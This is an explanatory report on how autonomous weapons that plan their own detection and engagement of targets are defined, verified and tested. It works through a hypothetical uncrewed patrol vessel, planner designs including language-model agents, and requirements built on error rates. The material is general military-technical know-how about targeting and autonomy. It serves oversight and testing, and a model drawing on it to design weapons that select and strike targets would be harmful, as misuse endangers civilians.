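# Verification and testing of weapons that plan their own detection and engagement of targets

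## What these weapons are and what testing has to show

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Such weapons predate the current interest in artificial intelligence. The US Navy has used Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that shoots down missiles approaching a ship, since 1980. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a legal study (Sari, 2026), describes how Phalanx searches, tracks, evaluates threats, fires and checks the result with no operator input during the engagement. Its task is easy in one respect, because such guns have mostly faced enemy missiles and aircraft in places with few civilians.

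Better sensors and machine learning now let designers try to build weapons for a wider range of targets in more crowded places. Some of the newer weapons carry a planner, software that chooses a sequence of actions (search, track, wait, engage) based on sensor data. A conventional guided missile follows a route to an aim point that a person set. Outsiders cannot easily tell how many weapons with planners exist. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) describes them as not yet in widespread development and notes that senior US officials have not publicly confirmed whether the country is building any. In June 2026, Bloomberg reported in *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, carried by NDTV, that revised US targeting doctrine states that future war "may require" completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's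 AI does not select or strike targets autonomously.

### A chosen target and a chosen kind of target

Anti-radiation missiles and the Harpy, an Israeli munition, both home on radar signals. A crew can fire an anti-radiation missile at a particular air defence radar that people picked out beforehand. When used this way, the missile's sensor only improves its aim, and Sari holds that the missile does no target selection because people finished choosing before launch. The Harpy is launched without a particular radar assigned to it. It flies over an area searching for radar signals, compares those it receives with a stored library of hostile ones, and attacks a match without further human confirmation. Its users therefore choose a kind of target and leave the weapon to find one.

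The US definitions in the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), follow roughly that line. Once activated, an autonomous weapon system "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A semi-autonomous weapon system may engage only individual targets, or specific target groups, that an operator has selected. It can still track and identify possible targets, point them out to the operator, rank the selected ones, time the shot and steer the final approach to the target unaided.

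A specific target group is a discrete set of things, such as a particular flight of enemy aircraft or a particular flotilla. A general class of target, or a type such as one model of tank, does not qualify. An operator who picks "frigates of that model" has therefore only described targets, and would have to pick particular ships, such as "those four ships", to select them.

In a hypothetical case, a navy permits an uncrewed patrol vessel to engage one named class of warship inside a marked sea area for 48 hours. Nobody tells the vessel which ship of that class to attack, or whether one will come.

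Under the US definitions, the patrol vessel is an autonomous weapon system because its commander designated a class of warship, which is a type of target and not a group. If the commander had instead designated a particular flotilla and limited the vessel to it, the same vessel with the same software could count as semi-autonomous. The Congressional Research Service points out that the categories depend on the operator's role, not on how sophisticated the machine is.

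Some "fire and forget" missiles lock on to an object only after launch, so in a physical sense they find their own targets. The Department of Defense still classes them as semi-autonomous if crews follow procedures that make it as likely as possible that only the selected target is in the sensor's view when it switches on. Sari notes that if the crew widens the search area so that the missile may engage any member of a class of targets, the weapon moves toward the autonomous category. The classification therefore depends partly on how the weapon is used, and test results from one manner of use do not automatically apply to another.

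The directive also defines operator-supervised autonomous weapon systems, which let operators step in and end an engagement before damage reaches an unacceptable level. The Congressional Research Service contrasts this "human on the loop" kind with full autonomy, but the directive classes it as a subset of autonomous weapons because the weapon still selects and engages targets unless somebody stops it. Testing a supervised weapon also has to show whether the operator can notice trouble and act in time.

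The Department of Defense directive requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". They can do this by deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, without steering it. An insider's account in War on the Rocks of the directive's 2023 revision says it is a myth that the directive prohibits some or all autonomous weapons, or that it requires a human in the loop for each tactical use of force.

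The directive is due to change. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Secretary of War (a secondary title for the Secretary of Defense) 90 days to update it. In a letter that month, US senator Gallego (2026) warned that a rapid rewrite could endanger US troops and allies, and asked what would offset any cut to testing. No new version seems to have become public by early December, and scholars writing in November still cited the 2023 definition.

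### The dispute over "select" and "identify"

The definitions depend on two verbs that have no agreed meaning. Tan (2026) writes in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that the Pentagon's push to put AI into weapons has exposed this lack of agreement as a critical gap. Governments have discussed these weapons at the United Nations since 2014, and Sari traces how a group of government experts kept changing its wording. In 2019 the group referred to autonomy in "identification, selection or engagement". A November 2024 draft used "identify and/or select, and engage". The May 2025 draft dropped "identify", on the grounds that selecting a target already includes identifying it, and the December 2025 draft restored it. The June 2026 text covers systems that can "identify, select, and engage", but excludes a system when the people behind the attack determine the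 specific target or group.

A definition that joins its functions with "and" covers fewer weapons, because a weapon must perform every listed function by itself to qualify. The choice of verbs also affects which weapons are covered. The United Kingdom argued in 2018 that Phalanx detects targets using parameters its controller specifies but cannot both detect and select a target on its own reasoning. That argument would exclude Phalanx, the oldest familiar example, from the definition.

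Sari finds at least five senses of "identify" in the debate. The word can mean noticing that an object is there, confirming that it is the same object chosen earlier, or matching it against a stored profile. Some speakers use it for the work people do before activation to build that profile, and others for the legal judgment that an object is a lawful military target. Since people always do part of this work, Sari concludes that neither identification nor selection is fully automated, even in a truly autonomous weapon. Sari therefore argues that a definition should be based on which tasks the operator performs and which the system performs.

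Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, doubt that any single definition is adequate. The US government and the Red Cross share what they call the standard view, which is broad enough to include missile interceptors and even landmines. The US directive explicitly excludes mines, and Sari would say that a mine reacts but does not choose. Stricter definitions are too narrow. In 2017 the British defence ministry reserved "autonomous" for systems that understand "higher-level intent and direction", which allowed it to state that it had no fully autonomous weapons. Lundgren and Wood also describe a definition that the UN group agreed in 2026, which adds that the engagement must result in loss of life. They find this too broad as well, because debris from an intercepted missile can kill people on the ground. They prefer a simple base definition, with further terms added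 for each kind of system.

One of their arguments concerns testing. Some writers include learning in the field in their definition of "autonomous". A weapon that rewrote its own program during use could almost certainly not go through the testing that lawful fielding requires, so adopting that definition would decide the debate in advance.

Sari's proposal is probably the most useful of these for testers, whatever diplomats decide, because a list of what the machine does after activation is also a list of what needs testing. For the patrol vessel, the list would include noticing ships, matching them to the profile of the named class, choosing among several matches and deciding when to attack. People still build the profile, but someone has to check it too.

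### Verification, validation and two kinds of testing

Verification means checking that a system meets its written specification. Validation means checking that it does what its users need in the setting where they will use it. The glossary of the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) describes the setting for validation as "the most realistic environment achievable".

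A system can meet its specification and still fail in use because the specification was wrong for its users. Suppose a smoke alarm must sound a high-pitched tone of a certain loudness within thirty seconds of smoke reaching its sensor. It passes laboratory tests for pitch, loudness and timing. The buyer then installs it in a home for elderly people, many of whom can no longer hear high notes, and those residents sleep through it.

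The same thing can happen to the patrol vessel. Its specification might require it to recognise the named class of warship at a stated range and in stated weather, and it might do so almost perfectly. But if a neutral navy has bought ships of that class and sails one through the marked area, the vessel will identify the class correctly and attack a neutral ship. The Department of Defense calls this an unintended engagement, which it defines as the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to target, including unacceptable collateral damage. Because the definition depends on what people intended, software can cause an unintended engagement even when it works exactly as programmed.

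Developmental testing takes place while engineers design and build a system, to find faults and measure performance. Operational testing has representative users operate the system in realistic conditions, to judge whether it is fit for service. Much verification happens in developmental testing and much validation in operational testing, but either kind of testing can contribute to both. For example, an early simulation can show that a requirement is wrong, and an exercise at sea can show that a vessel fails to meet a sound requirement.

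Pentagon policy already calls for developmental testers to start work while others are still writing the requirements, so that they can check whether each one is measurable, testable and achievable. The Department of Defense concedes in its guidebook that, in practice, testers have often had little part in that stage. It considers their early involvement much more important for autonomous systems, because engineers have to build the means of testing into the design. The department also favours overlapping test stages over the old sequence, in which contractor, developmental and operational tests each finished before the next began.

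### When the judgment is inside the machine

With a conventional weapon, testing covers the machine and leaves judgment to the operator. Testers of a guided missile check whether it flies, reaches the aim point and detonates there. The crew is responsible for choosing the right aim point, and a navy governs that choice through training, rules of engagement and a chain of command. The patrol vessel has no such division after activation. If a damaged ship turns for home, or a ferry crosses between the vessel and a warship, only the planner determines the response on the spot, so a test has to cover the planner's choices as well as the engine and the gun.

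Testers do not have to examine the whole of military judgment, because a weapon deployed today can take over only the last part of the targeting process. In NATO's procedure, as Sari describes it, political leaders approve the kinds of target, intelligence staff develop candidates, lawyers and commanders validate them, and planners rank them. Finally, a unit near the target establishes positive identification, meaning reasonable certainty that the object in front of it is a valid military objective. A deployed weapon lacks the computing power and the wider intelligence picture for the earlier steps. But in the last step people catch what has changed since the plan was made, such as a ship that has left or civilians who have arrived, and they have the least time to correct a mistake.

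The Department of Defense warns in its guidebook that when no operator is in continuous control, responsibility for safety moves from the user to the designer, the developer and the tester. A trained crew can make up for a gap in a manual, but testers of a weapon that plans its own engagements have to find the gap beforehand, often in a specification that the guidebook describes as too broad, too narrow, inconsistent or untestable. If the weapon relies on components whose inner workings nobody can inspect, good results in tested scenarios don't show how it will perform in untested ones.

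### What the tests have to show

The Department of Defense asks for "sufficient confidence" on three points, and it expects that confidence to come from verification, validation, testing, training and doctrine together.

One requirement is that the weapon functions as anticipated in realistic conditions "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". An opponent who learns how a patrol vessel behaves will change its own behaviour, so a success rate from last year's trials applies only to how the opponent behaved then.

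Another is that the weapon completes engagements within the time, area and other limits that commanders and operators intended, and otherwise ends the engagement or obtains further input from an operator. Suppose the patrol vessel has followed a warship for three hours when its 48 hours run out. It then has to break off or request input from an operator. If it has lost contact with its base, it can only break off, so testers need to see it do so in the middle of an engagement and without radio contact.

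The last is that the weapon is robust enough to minimise the probability and consequences of failures. The department's definition of failure includes coding errors, malfunctions, human error, confusing controls, jamming, decoys and unanticipated situations on the battlefield. If an enemy fools the patrol vessel, that therefore counts as a failure, even if every part of the vessel worked.

The Department of Defense explains that "minimise" here means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", not achieving the lowest possible risk, which a patrol vessel could do by never firing. Testers therefore have to measure both attacks on the wrong ships and failures to attack the right ones. Designers can usually reduce one kind of error by allowing more of the other.

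The directive gives no figure for "acceptable". It makes a senior official responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, and it ties the standard of testing to the potential consequences of an unintended engagement. One figure could hardly suit every setting, as some invented numbers show. Suppose the patrol vessel wrongly matches 1 in 100 of the other ships it meets and (unrealistically) that its errors are independent. If it meets 5 other ships in 48 hours, the chance of at least one false match is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 5%. In a busy shipping lane with 200 ships, it is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. Reducing the risk in the shipping lane to 1% per mission would require an error rate of about 1 in 20,000.

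## How sensor readings become a plan to engage a target

A weapon with a planner repeatedly takes sensor readings, works out what they mean, chooses an action and carries it out. John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel, described decisions in combat as a similar loop of observe, orient, decide and act. The Department of Defense uses the same four steps to organise the testing of autonomous systems. Observing and acting involve contact with the physical world, but orienting and deciding happen entirely in software, so testers can study those two steps by connecting the software to a simulated sea and running far more patrols than a navy could sail.

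### One patrol, stage by stage

Before the vessel leaves port for its 48-hour patrol, its commander loads the profile of the named class and the other mission limits. The marked area is a square of sea 100 nautical miles on each side. The vessel must keep enough fuel in reserve to return home and must hold fire when another ship is close to the target. It has radar, cameras, navigation instruments, a receiver for the position reports that merchant ships broadcast, and a radio link that may fail. Its software is always in one recorded operating state, such as searching, tracking, engaging or returning.

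Twenty hours into the patrol, the radar picks up an echo 12 miles away. A tester needs to know how large the errors in such readings are, and how much they grow in rain, darkness or rough water. The simplest way to find out is to put a ship at a known position and compare that position with the readings. The Department of Defense also wants testers to check whether a system detects the failure of one of its sensors, and whether the sensors supply enough information for the decisions that depend on them. For example, a camera that works as designed may still be unable to distinguish two similar classes of warship at the distance where the vessel has to decide.

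The software next adds the echo to its world model, the internal record of where the vessel is, what is around it and what the software expects to happen. It checks whether the echo, a blurred camera image and a broadcast position all come from the same ship. Then it creates an entry for the ship with its estimated course and speed and the probability that it belongs to the named class. The planner can use only information that the model can represent. If the model cannot record that a ship is under tow, for example, the planner will treat a towed warship like any other.

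Haugh, Sparrow and Tate (2018) argue in *The Status of Test, Evaluation, Verification, and Validation (TEV&V) of Autonomous Systems*, a paper for the US Institute for Defense Analyses, that a weapon's model of its surroundings must hold the right kind of information, at a resolution good enough for the mission. More detail does not necessarily make the model better. A detailed chart of the seabed, for example, is little help to a vessel that keeps no record of which ships carry passengers. Testers therefore need access to the model so that they can compare its entries with the ships' true positions and identities, minute by minute. They should also rerun the same patrol with different starting settings, because the Department of Defense warns that these settings can greatly affect performance and be hard to observe.

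The vessel now has several competing goals: identify the new contact, search the water it has not yet covered, avoid collisions, stay inside the square and keep its fuel reserve. The commander's limits stay fixed, but the software re-ranks the other goals as the situation changes. Testers look for conflicts between goals. For example, if the vessel can avoid a trawler only by crossing the boundary, they check which goal takes priority, whether the same goal does so every time, and how long the software switches between the two before settling on one.

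The planner generates several plans for pursuing the goal at the top of the list. The vessel could approach the contact for a better look, wait for it to come closer, search elsewhere and return later, or ask an operator. For each plan, the software predicts the time, the fuel and the chance of a firm identification, then combines these predictions into a score. Testers can compare the predictions with what happens afterwards. They also need to record how long the planning took, whether the planner missed a better option, and whether any plan that broke one of the commander's limits came close to being chosen.

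As the vessel approaches, any errors in the planner's assumptions about the hull and engine begin to matter. The Department of Defense lists wrong assumptions about hardware among the causes of trouble. If the planner assumes a tight turn but the vessel turns more slowly in a heavy swell, its distance estimates will be wrong. The basic measurement is the difference between what the software ordered and what the vessel did. For an engagement, testers also need to measure the delay between the last check of the firing conditions and the release of the weapon, because the conditions can change in between.

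The camera image then sharpens and the contact looks like the named class, but a ferry is crossing towards it. The vessel has to drop the plan to engage, go back to tracking and compare its options again. If the planner takes 30 seconds to revise its plan, a ferry travelling at 20 knots will be about 300 metres from the position the planner used. Testers measure that delay, and they check that the vessel can abandon a plan halfway through without getting stuck or switching back and forth between two plans.

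If the vessel has closed on a fishing boat, its track on a chart will not show why. Haugh and colleagues separate faults of perception (the vessel mistook the boat for a warship), reasoning (it identified the boat but drew a wrong conclusion) and selection (it understood the situation but picked a bad plan). Testers then have to work out whether the cause was a coding error, an unsuitable algorithm or bad training data. Haugh and colleagues recommend "cognitive instrumentation", measuring the internal states of the decision software much as engineers measure temperature and pressure inside an engine. Without it, they expect diagnosis to be "slow at best and impossible at worst".

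### Four ways to build the decision-maker

How much such instruments can reveal depends on the kind of software that makes the decisions. In *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Boulanin and Verbruggen (2017) divide control systems into reactive and deliberative ones.

The simplest reactive system is a fixed rule. A landmine, for example, detonates if the weight on it falls within a set range. Some reactive systems also use a stored model, as a robot vacuum cleaner uses a map of the room, but they still respond to a situation directly, without comparing the possible outcomes of different actions. The patrol vessel could use a fixed rule to turn away whenever another ship comes within 500 metres. Rules work well for tasks like this, but badly when the right response depends on something the sensors cannot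 detect at that moment.

A symbolic planner works from a list of actions, each with preconditions (what must be true before the action is possible) and effects (what will be true afterwards). "Identify the contact" might require the contact to be within camera range. "Approach the contact" has the effect of bringing it within range, but uses fuel and time. If the goal is to identify the contact, the planner searches for a chain of actions in which each makes the next possible, and finds "approach, then identify". If several chains reach the goal, the planner ranks them using a value function, which assigns a number to each outcome.

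Nobody had to write that chain down in advance, so such a planner can handle situations its designers did not foresee. Boulanin and Verbruggen add that it still does only what people programmed it to do, however complex the program. Some planners pick at random among options to avoid searching every combination, and these can produce different plans from identical inputs. The two researchers found that designers therefore rarely used random choice in systems whose failure could kill people. Engineers can sometimes prove properties of a symbolic planner mathematically.

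Reinforcement learning uses trial and error to produce a policy, a function that turns the current situation into an action. The software acts in a simulator, receives a numerical reward for good results, and adjusts its internal numbers so that rewarded actions become more likely. The patrol vessel's reward might add points for each warship identified and subtract points for fuel burned. The policy may behave as if it had planned ahead without containing any plan that a person could read. Haugh and colleagues compare the output of machine learning to an intuition or hunch, because there is no step-by-step logic to trace. A policy can also go wrong when conditions differ from those in training, a problem known as distribution shift.

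Agents built on language models are the newest family. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical design. A control loop, called the orchestrator, breaks a goal into tasks and repeatedly calls the model to interpret the situation and pick the next step. Memory carries information from one step or session to the next, and tools connect the agent to sensors and databases. An agent may also hand tasks to other agents in ordinary language.

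Most public reports of such agents concern command and control, where the output goes to a person. In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, which is meant to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and present commanders with options. MIT Lincoln Laboratory has built a prototype team of agents for mission planning. But at least one company has used language-model agents to run a test strike.

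| Family | What testers can inspect | What they can repeat exactly | What stays opaque |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | Every rule and threshold | The response, given the same readings and stored data | Little in the rules, though a learned image recogniser may feed them |
| Symbolic planner | Actions, preconditions, effects, scores and rejected plans | The plan, if testers fix the inputs, the timing and any random choices | A short reason for the result, once the search is very large |
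| Learned policy | The reward, the training scenarios and the choices made | The choice of a frozen policy on identical inputs, if it does not pick at random | Why a given situation leads to a given action |
| Language-model agent | Instructions, messages, tool calls and stored memory | The starting conditions, but often not the run | The model's internal workings, which its written reasons may not match |

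Richard and colleagues cite experiments in which language models gave different answers on repeated runs, even under settings that users expect to remove all variation. In an agent, each answer becomes part of the next input, so the differences build up. If a repeat run had an independent 5% chance of diverging at each of 12 steps, only about 54% of repeat runs (0.95¹²) would follow the original path to the end. An agent that keeps its memory between sessions can also behave differently a week after its test, even if nobody has updated the software.

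A language-model agent's written reasons are weaker evidence than they appear, though its readable messages and tool calls can make it look more open to inspection than a learned policy. Haugh and colleagues, writing before such agents existed, pointed out that testers still have to check a system's reports of its own reasons against measurements of what happened inside it.

A real weapon would probably mix these families. The patrol vessel might use a learned recogniser to classify ships, a symbolic planner to choose among actions and a fixed rule to stop it at the boundary. Testers could read the planner's whole search and still not know why the recogniser gave a fishing boat a 90% chance of being a warship.

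### What planning adds

A navy might accept these difficulties because the vessel can't search its whole area in one patrol. The area covers 10,000 square miles. If the vessel travels at 10 knots and can classify ships up to 5 miles away on either side, it examines 100 square miles an hour. Over the whole patrol that comes to 4,800, less than half of the area, even if it never covers the same water twice. A fixed route would give empty water as much time as a busy channel, whereas a planner can send the vessel where ships are more likely to be and change the search as contacts appear.

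Targets also move. A warship with a top speed of 15 knots that was seen three hours ago may now be anywhere within 45 nautical miles, a circle of about 6,400 square nautical miles. A stored aim point is useless by then. A planner can estimate where the ship has gone and update the estimate with each new reading. Some weapons already do this for a target that a person has chosen. Boulanin and Verbruggen cite Meteor, a European long-range air-to-air missile, whose control system searches for the quickest and most energy-efficient route to a predetermined target and then tracks it until it can attack. Planning and target selection are therefore separate abilities, and a weapon may have only one of them.

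An onboard planner also lets a weapon continue when its radio link fails. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) report in *Stop Saying "AI"* that Ukrainian firms sell "last mile" modules, which take over the final approach when Russian jamming cuts off the pilot. They note that such add-ons often do not make a weapon properly autonomous, since the software only takes over when human control fails. But losing the link matters a great deal for testing, because the pilot can no longer stop a mistake.

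The fourth gain comes from dividing the work. Three patrol vessels could examine up to 14,400 square miles in 48 hours, enough to cover the whole square, if their planners divide the area sensibly and reassign the part of any vessel that breaks down. The vessels would also have to avoid attacking the same ship twice. Wood and colleagues point to a problem specific to groups, which is how each member behaves after it loses contact with the others.

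### Where real weapons stand

Public sources rarely reveal what software a weapon runs, so any ranking of real systems from those that only react to those that plan is rough. Wood and colleagues say they had to rely on educated guesswork for the more secret systems. It helps to distinguish what a weapon has done in front of witnesses, what its maker says it can do, and whether any armed force has bought it.

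Air-defence guns and missiles mostly react to threats, with little planning, and have the longest record. Boulanin and Verbruggen found in 2017 that most weapons able to find and engage targets by themselves were defensive. These operated under human supervision and were meant to fire on their own only when an attack came too fast for people to respond. A system like Phalanx ranks threats, but it stays with its ship and has seconds to act, so it has little need to compare long sequences of actions.

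In 2017, loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they find something to attack, were the only offensive weapons known to detect and engage targets unaided. One of them, the Harpy, does so mainly by matching radar signals against its library. A Swedish demonstration in January 2026 involved more choice. According to Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano*, a low-cost munition from BAE Systems Bofors, running software by the start-up Scaleout Systems, searched for about 200 seconds, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle above the other possible targets, flew to it and dropped an explosive. The mission took less than 320 seconds and needed no radio link, though a pilot stood by as a safeguard.

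People had set the limits of that mission beforehand. Amir (2026), in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, stresses that the drone relied on a map drawn by humans and notes that BAE's press release doesn't mention the strike. Public knowledge of the strike therefore seems to depend heavily on Scaleout's account. Tom's Hardware reported that no official NATO procurement order or combat use had followed. A five-minute flight inside a prepared area is modest evidence of how a weapon would perform when it might have to search for hours.

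Long-range anti-ship missiles are closer to the patrol vessel's job. Wood and colleagues count LRASM, a US missile built by Lockheed Martin, among the weapons already in use that finally select a target within limits set by people. They say it can pick out specific ships in a group. If an operator has chosen that group, the missile is semi-autonomous under the US definitions. There is no public explanation of how the missile makes its choice.

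The South Korean firm Hanwha makes an anti-tank missile, Cheongeom, with an algorithm reportedly trained on more than 800,000 image frames. Wood and colleagues calculated that this equals 3.7 to 9.25 hours of continuous video, depending on the frame rate, and they question whether that is enough for a weapon likely to kill people. The frames also train the algorithm to recognise targets, so even a far larger number would not be evidence that the missile plans well.

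Cooperative munitions, which divide a task among themselves, appear to be mostly in development. In February 2026 Wood and colleagues thought that drone swarms coordinated by AI might arrive soon. Jacobs, in *AI agents push battlefield autonomy closer to reality in military tests*, describes one of the more ambitious public demonstrations, by the US start-up Scout AI. An operator entered a command phrase, and a large model then planned the mission and assigned parts of it to smaller models on a ground vehicle and several drones. The vehicle drove to a waypoint and launched the drones, and one of them destroyed an unarmed truck without real-time human intervention.

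Scout AI claims much more for the product than that single success shows. According to New Atlas' *Fury platform brings agentic AI to battlefield drones*, the company says older systems follow elaborate if-then scripts, while its own software is supposed to devise ways around obstacles that nobody coded for. One destroyed truck on a closed site doesn't show how often the software manages this, or what it does when it fails. The company expected to need at least another year of development before deployment. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, told reporters that it is hard to verify that such models behave reliably.

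Collaborative combat aircraft, uncrewed jets that fly alongside piloted fighters, are closest to large-scale service. The US Air Force calls them semi-autonomous. Military Times' *US Air Force awards first CCA production contracts to General Atomics, Anduril* (2026) reported that the Air Force ordered two designs into production in June 2026 and said it could buy more than 150 aircraft by the end of the decade. One set of software flies the aircraft and another carries out the mission. At first the mission software will be limited to using air-to-air weapons and exchanging orders and sensor data with pilots, according to FlightGlobal's *US Air Force confirms selection of first autonomous fighter coming by year-end* (2026).

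In February the Air Force planned to choose the aircraft and the mission software together by the end of 2026. By June it had approved the aircraft and opened a new competition for the software among six companies, and it expects to choose a main supplier by summer 2027. Production has started before the Air Force has chosen the planner the aircraft will carry. Tests of the airframe will remain useful whichever company wins, but tests of one company's mission software will reveal little about another's.

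Recent flights have mostly tested how well the aircraft carry out orders. In October 2026 an F-22 pilot gave broad instructions to a single uncrewed YFQ-44A, whose software turned them into manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks, according to ExecutiveGov's *F-22 Pilot Directs YFQ-44A CCA in Airborne Control Test*. In November the other design, the YFQ-42A, fired a real air-to-air missile at a digital target over the Mojave Desert, according to Stassis (2026), in *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition*. Singsit's (2026) *YFQ-42 CCA launches AIM-120 from internal bay* reported that earlier tests had measured how precisely the aircraft follows an operator's commands. Following a command and releasing a missile belong to the "act" step of Boyd's loop, and success there is not evidence that the aircraft would choose the right target.

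Other countries have similar projects. Wood and colleagues list Boeing's MQ-28 Ghost Bat and the Turkish Kizilelma as aircraft in development that are intended to have full autonomy across a range of tasks. In 2025 the German firm Helsing's Centaur software, trained by reinforcement learning, flew a Saab Gripen E in mock combat against a piloted Gripen, with a human on board to supervise. Helsing says Centaur can gain decades of virtual air combat experience in 24 hours. That figure measures how much the software has practised, not how well it has learned or how closely the simulator resembled real combat.

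### Why plans are harder to test than reactions

A small error early in the chain can change which plan the vessel chooses, and therefore the rest of the patrol. Suppose the vessel has found two unidentified contacts and must decide which to inspect first. Its value function gives each contact 100 points multiplied by the probability that it belongs to the named class, minus one point for each mile of travel. Contact A is 10 miles to the north with a probability of 50%, so it scores 50 − 10 = 40. Contact B is 14 miles to the south with a probability of 53%, so it scores 53 − 14 = 39. The vessel goes north. If a slightly miscalibrated camera raises B's probability to 55%, B scores 41 and the vessel goes south.

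A difference of two percentage points has sent the weapon to the other side of the area, where it will meet different ships and have a different amount of fuel left. A fixed rule can also give the wrong response when a reading is close to its threshold. But if the rule has no memory, the mistake affects only that response, because the next one is based on a new reading.

The Department of Defense warns that delay, noise or miscalibration in one part of the loop can cause growing errors in the others, and that the assembled system can fail even when each component seems to work. Testers who feed a planner clean, artificial inputs will therefore tend to overrate it. The planner in the example above would have passed such a test because it correctly chose the higher score both times.

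The vessel's behaviour also depends on what happened earlier in its patrol. On two patrols, it might reach the same place at hour 30 with the same warship ahead, but follow the warship on one and turn for home on the other because it has burned much of its fuel chasing a false contact. Both choices may be correct, but a tester who records only the scene at hour 30 will see the vessel act differently in apparently identical circumstances. To judge either choice, the tester needs the record of the patrol and the contents of the world model.

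A planner also influences what it senses next, which makes controlled experiments hard to run. Richard and colleagues raise this problem for language-model agents that choose their own sources of information. When testers change one condition, the agent may consult different sources, so the testers cannot easily tell which change caused the new result. The patrol vessel would present the same problem even without a language model. If fog leads it to search closer to the coast, it will meet more fishing boats, and a rise in false alarms could come from the fog's effect on the cameras or from the extra boats.

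Finally, the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially with the number of decisions. Suppose a patrol has 12 decision points, and at each one the vessel can search, approach, wait, ask an operator or break off. If each decision depended only on the readings at that moment, testers could examine each point separately, for a total of 12 × 5 = 60 combinations of situation and action. If earlier choices affect later ones, there are 5¹², or 244,140,625, sequences to examine. A simulator running one sequence per second would need more than seven and a half years to run them all.

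Many of those sequences are impossible, since a vessel that has broken off and returned home will not then approach a target, and many others differ in harmless ways. But the count covers only one weather pattern, one set of ships and one starting fuel load. Including ten combinations of these conditions would raise it to more than 2.4 billion.

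## Writing requirements that a test can check

Nobody can write down the right response to each of 244 million action sequences, so the patrol vessel's buyers have to write general requirements, and testers have to apply them to behaviour that nobody listed in advance. Writing testable requirements is routine for most of a weapon. In its guidebook, the Department of Defense calls requirements for hardware, power and communications tractable, but says those for autonomous behaviour often are not.

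### Too much detail or too little

The department's example is a robot arm that must grasp a tool while avoiding other objects in its workspace. Engineers without a background in autonomy tend to make one of two mistakes. Some prescribe the behaviour so closely that the designer has nothing left to decide and the details conflict. For example, an arm that "shall not contact objects" cannot grasp a tool. If the engineers instead list the objects to avoid, the requirement allows the arm to hit anything not on the list, such as a cup that somebody puts down later. Other engineers remove every behaviour that looks untestable, leaving only a top-level sentence, and the designer has to guess the rest.

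Both mistakes happen because an action that is right in one situation can be wrong in another, and nobody knows all the situations when writing the requirements. Human crews hide this problem by filling in what their orders leave out. For example, an order to a ship's captain does not have to mention lifeboats. For software, someone has to state such assumptions explicitly.

The department advises writers to state what the system should do, and to specify how only when the method matters. It also advises them to say which decisions the machine makes, ask for the minimum capability needed, use measurable goals, and check the requirements for conflicts with each other. People often copy existing practice into a requirement without noticing. For example, "The vessel shall search in parallel lines" would prevent the planner from sending the vessel where ships are more likely to be, which is a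 main reason for having a planner.

Tate and Sparrow (2018), in *Acquisition Challenges of Autonomous Systems*, identify another difficulty with requirements that say what a system must not do. A rifle's safety certificate covers the risk that the rifle explodes in the user's face, but not the risk that a soldier shoots a civilian, which armies manage by selecting and training soldiers. An autonomous weapon's design has to prevent such attacks, so testing has to cover them too. One good shot shows that a marksman can hit a target, but no number of patrols can show that an autonomous vessel will never attack a ferry. Tate and Sparrow note that, in practice, authorities settle for reasonable confidence. The requirement "never attack a ferry" therefore has to become a very low tolerated rate of such attacks. A flat "never" still makes sense for things that the software controls completely, such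 as sending a release command after the mission has ended.

### Rewriting "engage only valid targets"

No vessel could clearly fail the requirement "Engage only valid targets", because it doesn't define "valid". The version below breaks it into parts that a vessel can fail. All the figures are invented.

| Part | Requirement | What testers try |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted class | The vessel shall release a weapon only at a ship of the named class. | Similar classes, and ships with damage or new paint |
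| Area | The target shall be inside the marked square when the weapon arrives. | Targets heading for the boundary, and errors in navigation |
| Time limit | No weapon shall arrive after hour 48. | Engagements in progress as time runs out, with no radio link |
| Minimum confidence | The vessel shall hold fire unless it puts the probability of a correct identification at 99% or more. Its stated probabilities shall match the results in the expected traffic. | Many contacts, grouped by stated probability, with a count of how many were right |
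| When unsure | Below 99%, the vessel shall keep tracking, ask an operator or leave. Silence from the operator shall not count as permission. | Poor images, conflicting sensors and a lost link |
| Unintended engagements | At most 1 patrol in 1,000 shall include one. | Whole patrols in realistic traffic |
| Missed targets | The vessel shall engage at least 70% of the ships that meet every condition above. | The same patrols, with permitted targets present |

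"The vessel shall not fire outside the area" could refer to the position of the vessel, of the target at launch or of the target at impact, and each reading needs a different test. The last row is there because a vessel that never fires would pass all the others.

These requirements still allow an attack on a neutral navy's ship of the named class, and software that recognises only the class can't prevent one. Before each patrol, the commander would have to confirm that no neutral ship of the class is likely to enter the area, and the requirements would have to state this as an assumption. Test results would then apply only to patrols for which the commander had made that check.

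### Errors per contact and errors per patrol

A classifier's error rate is easiest to measure per contact, but the commander has to accept or refuse the risk of a whole patrol. The 1% error rate from the earlier example leads to at least one mistake on about 5% of patrols with five independent contacts, and on about 87% of those with 200. The requirement therefore has to state a rate per patrol and the traffic it assumes.

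Designers can work backwards from that rate to the highest acceptable error rate per contact. If *R* is the tolerated chance of an error per patrol and *n* is the number of contacts per patrol, the limit is 1 − (1 − *R*)^(1/*n*), which is close to *R*/*n* when *R* is small. For example, if errors are tolerated in 1 patrol in 1,000 and each patrol has 200 contacts, the limit is about 1 error in 200,000 contacts. The number of trials needed to demonstrate such a rate depends on the choice of test cases.

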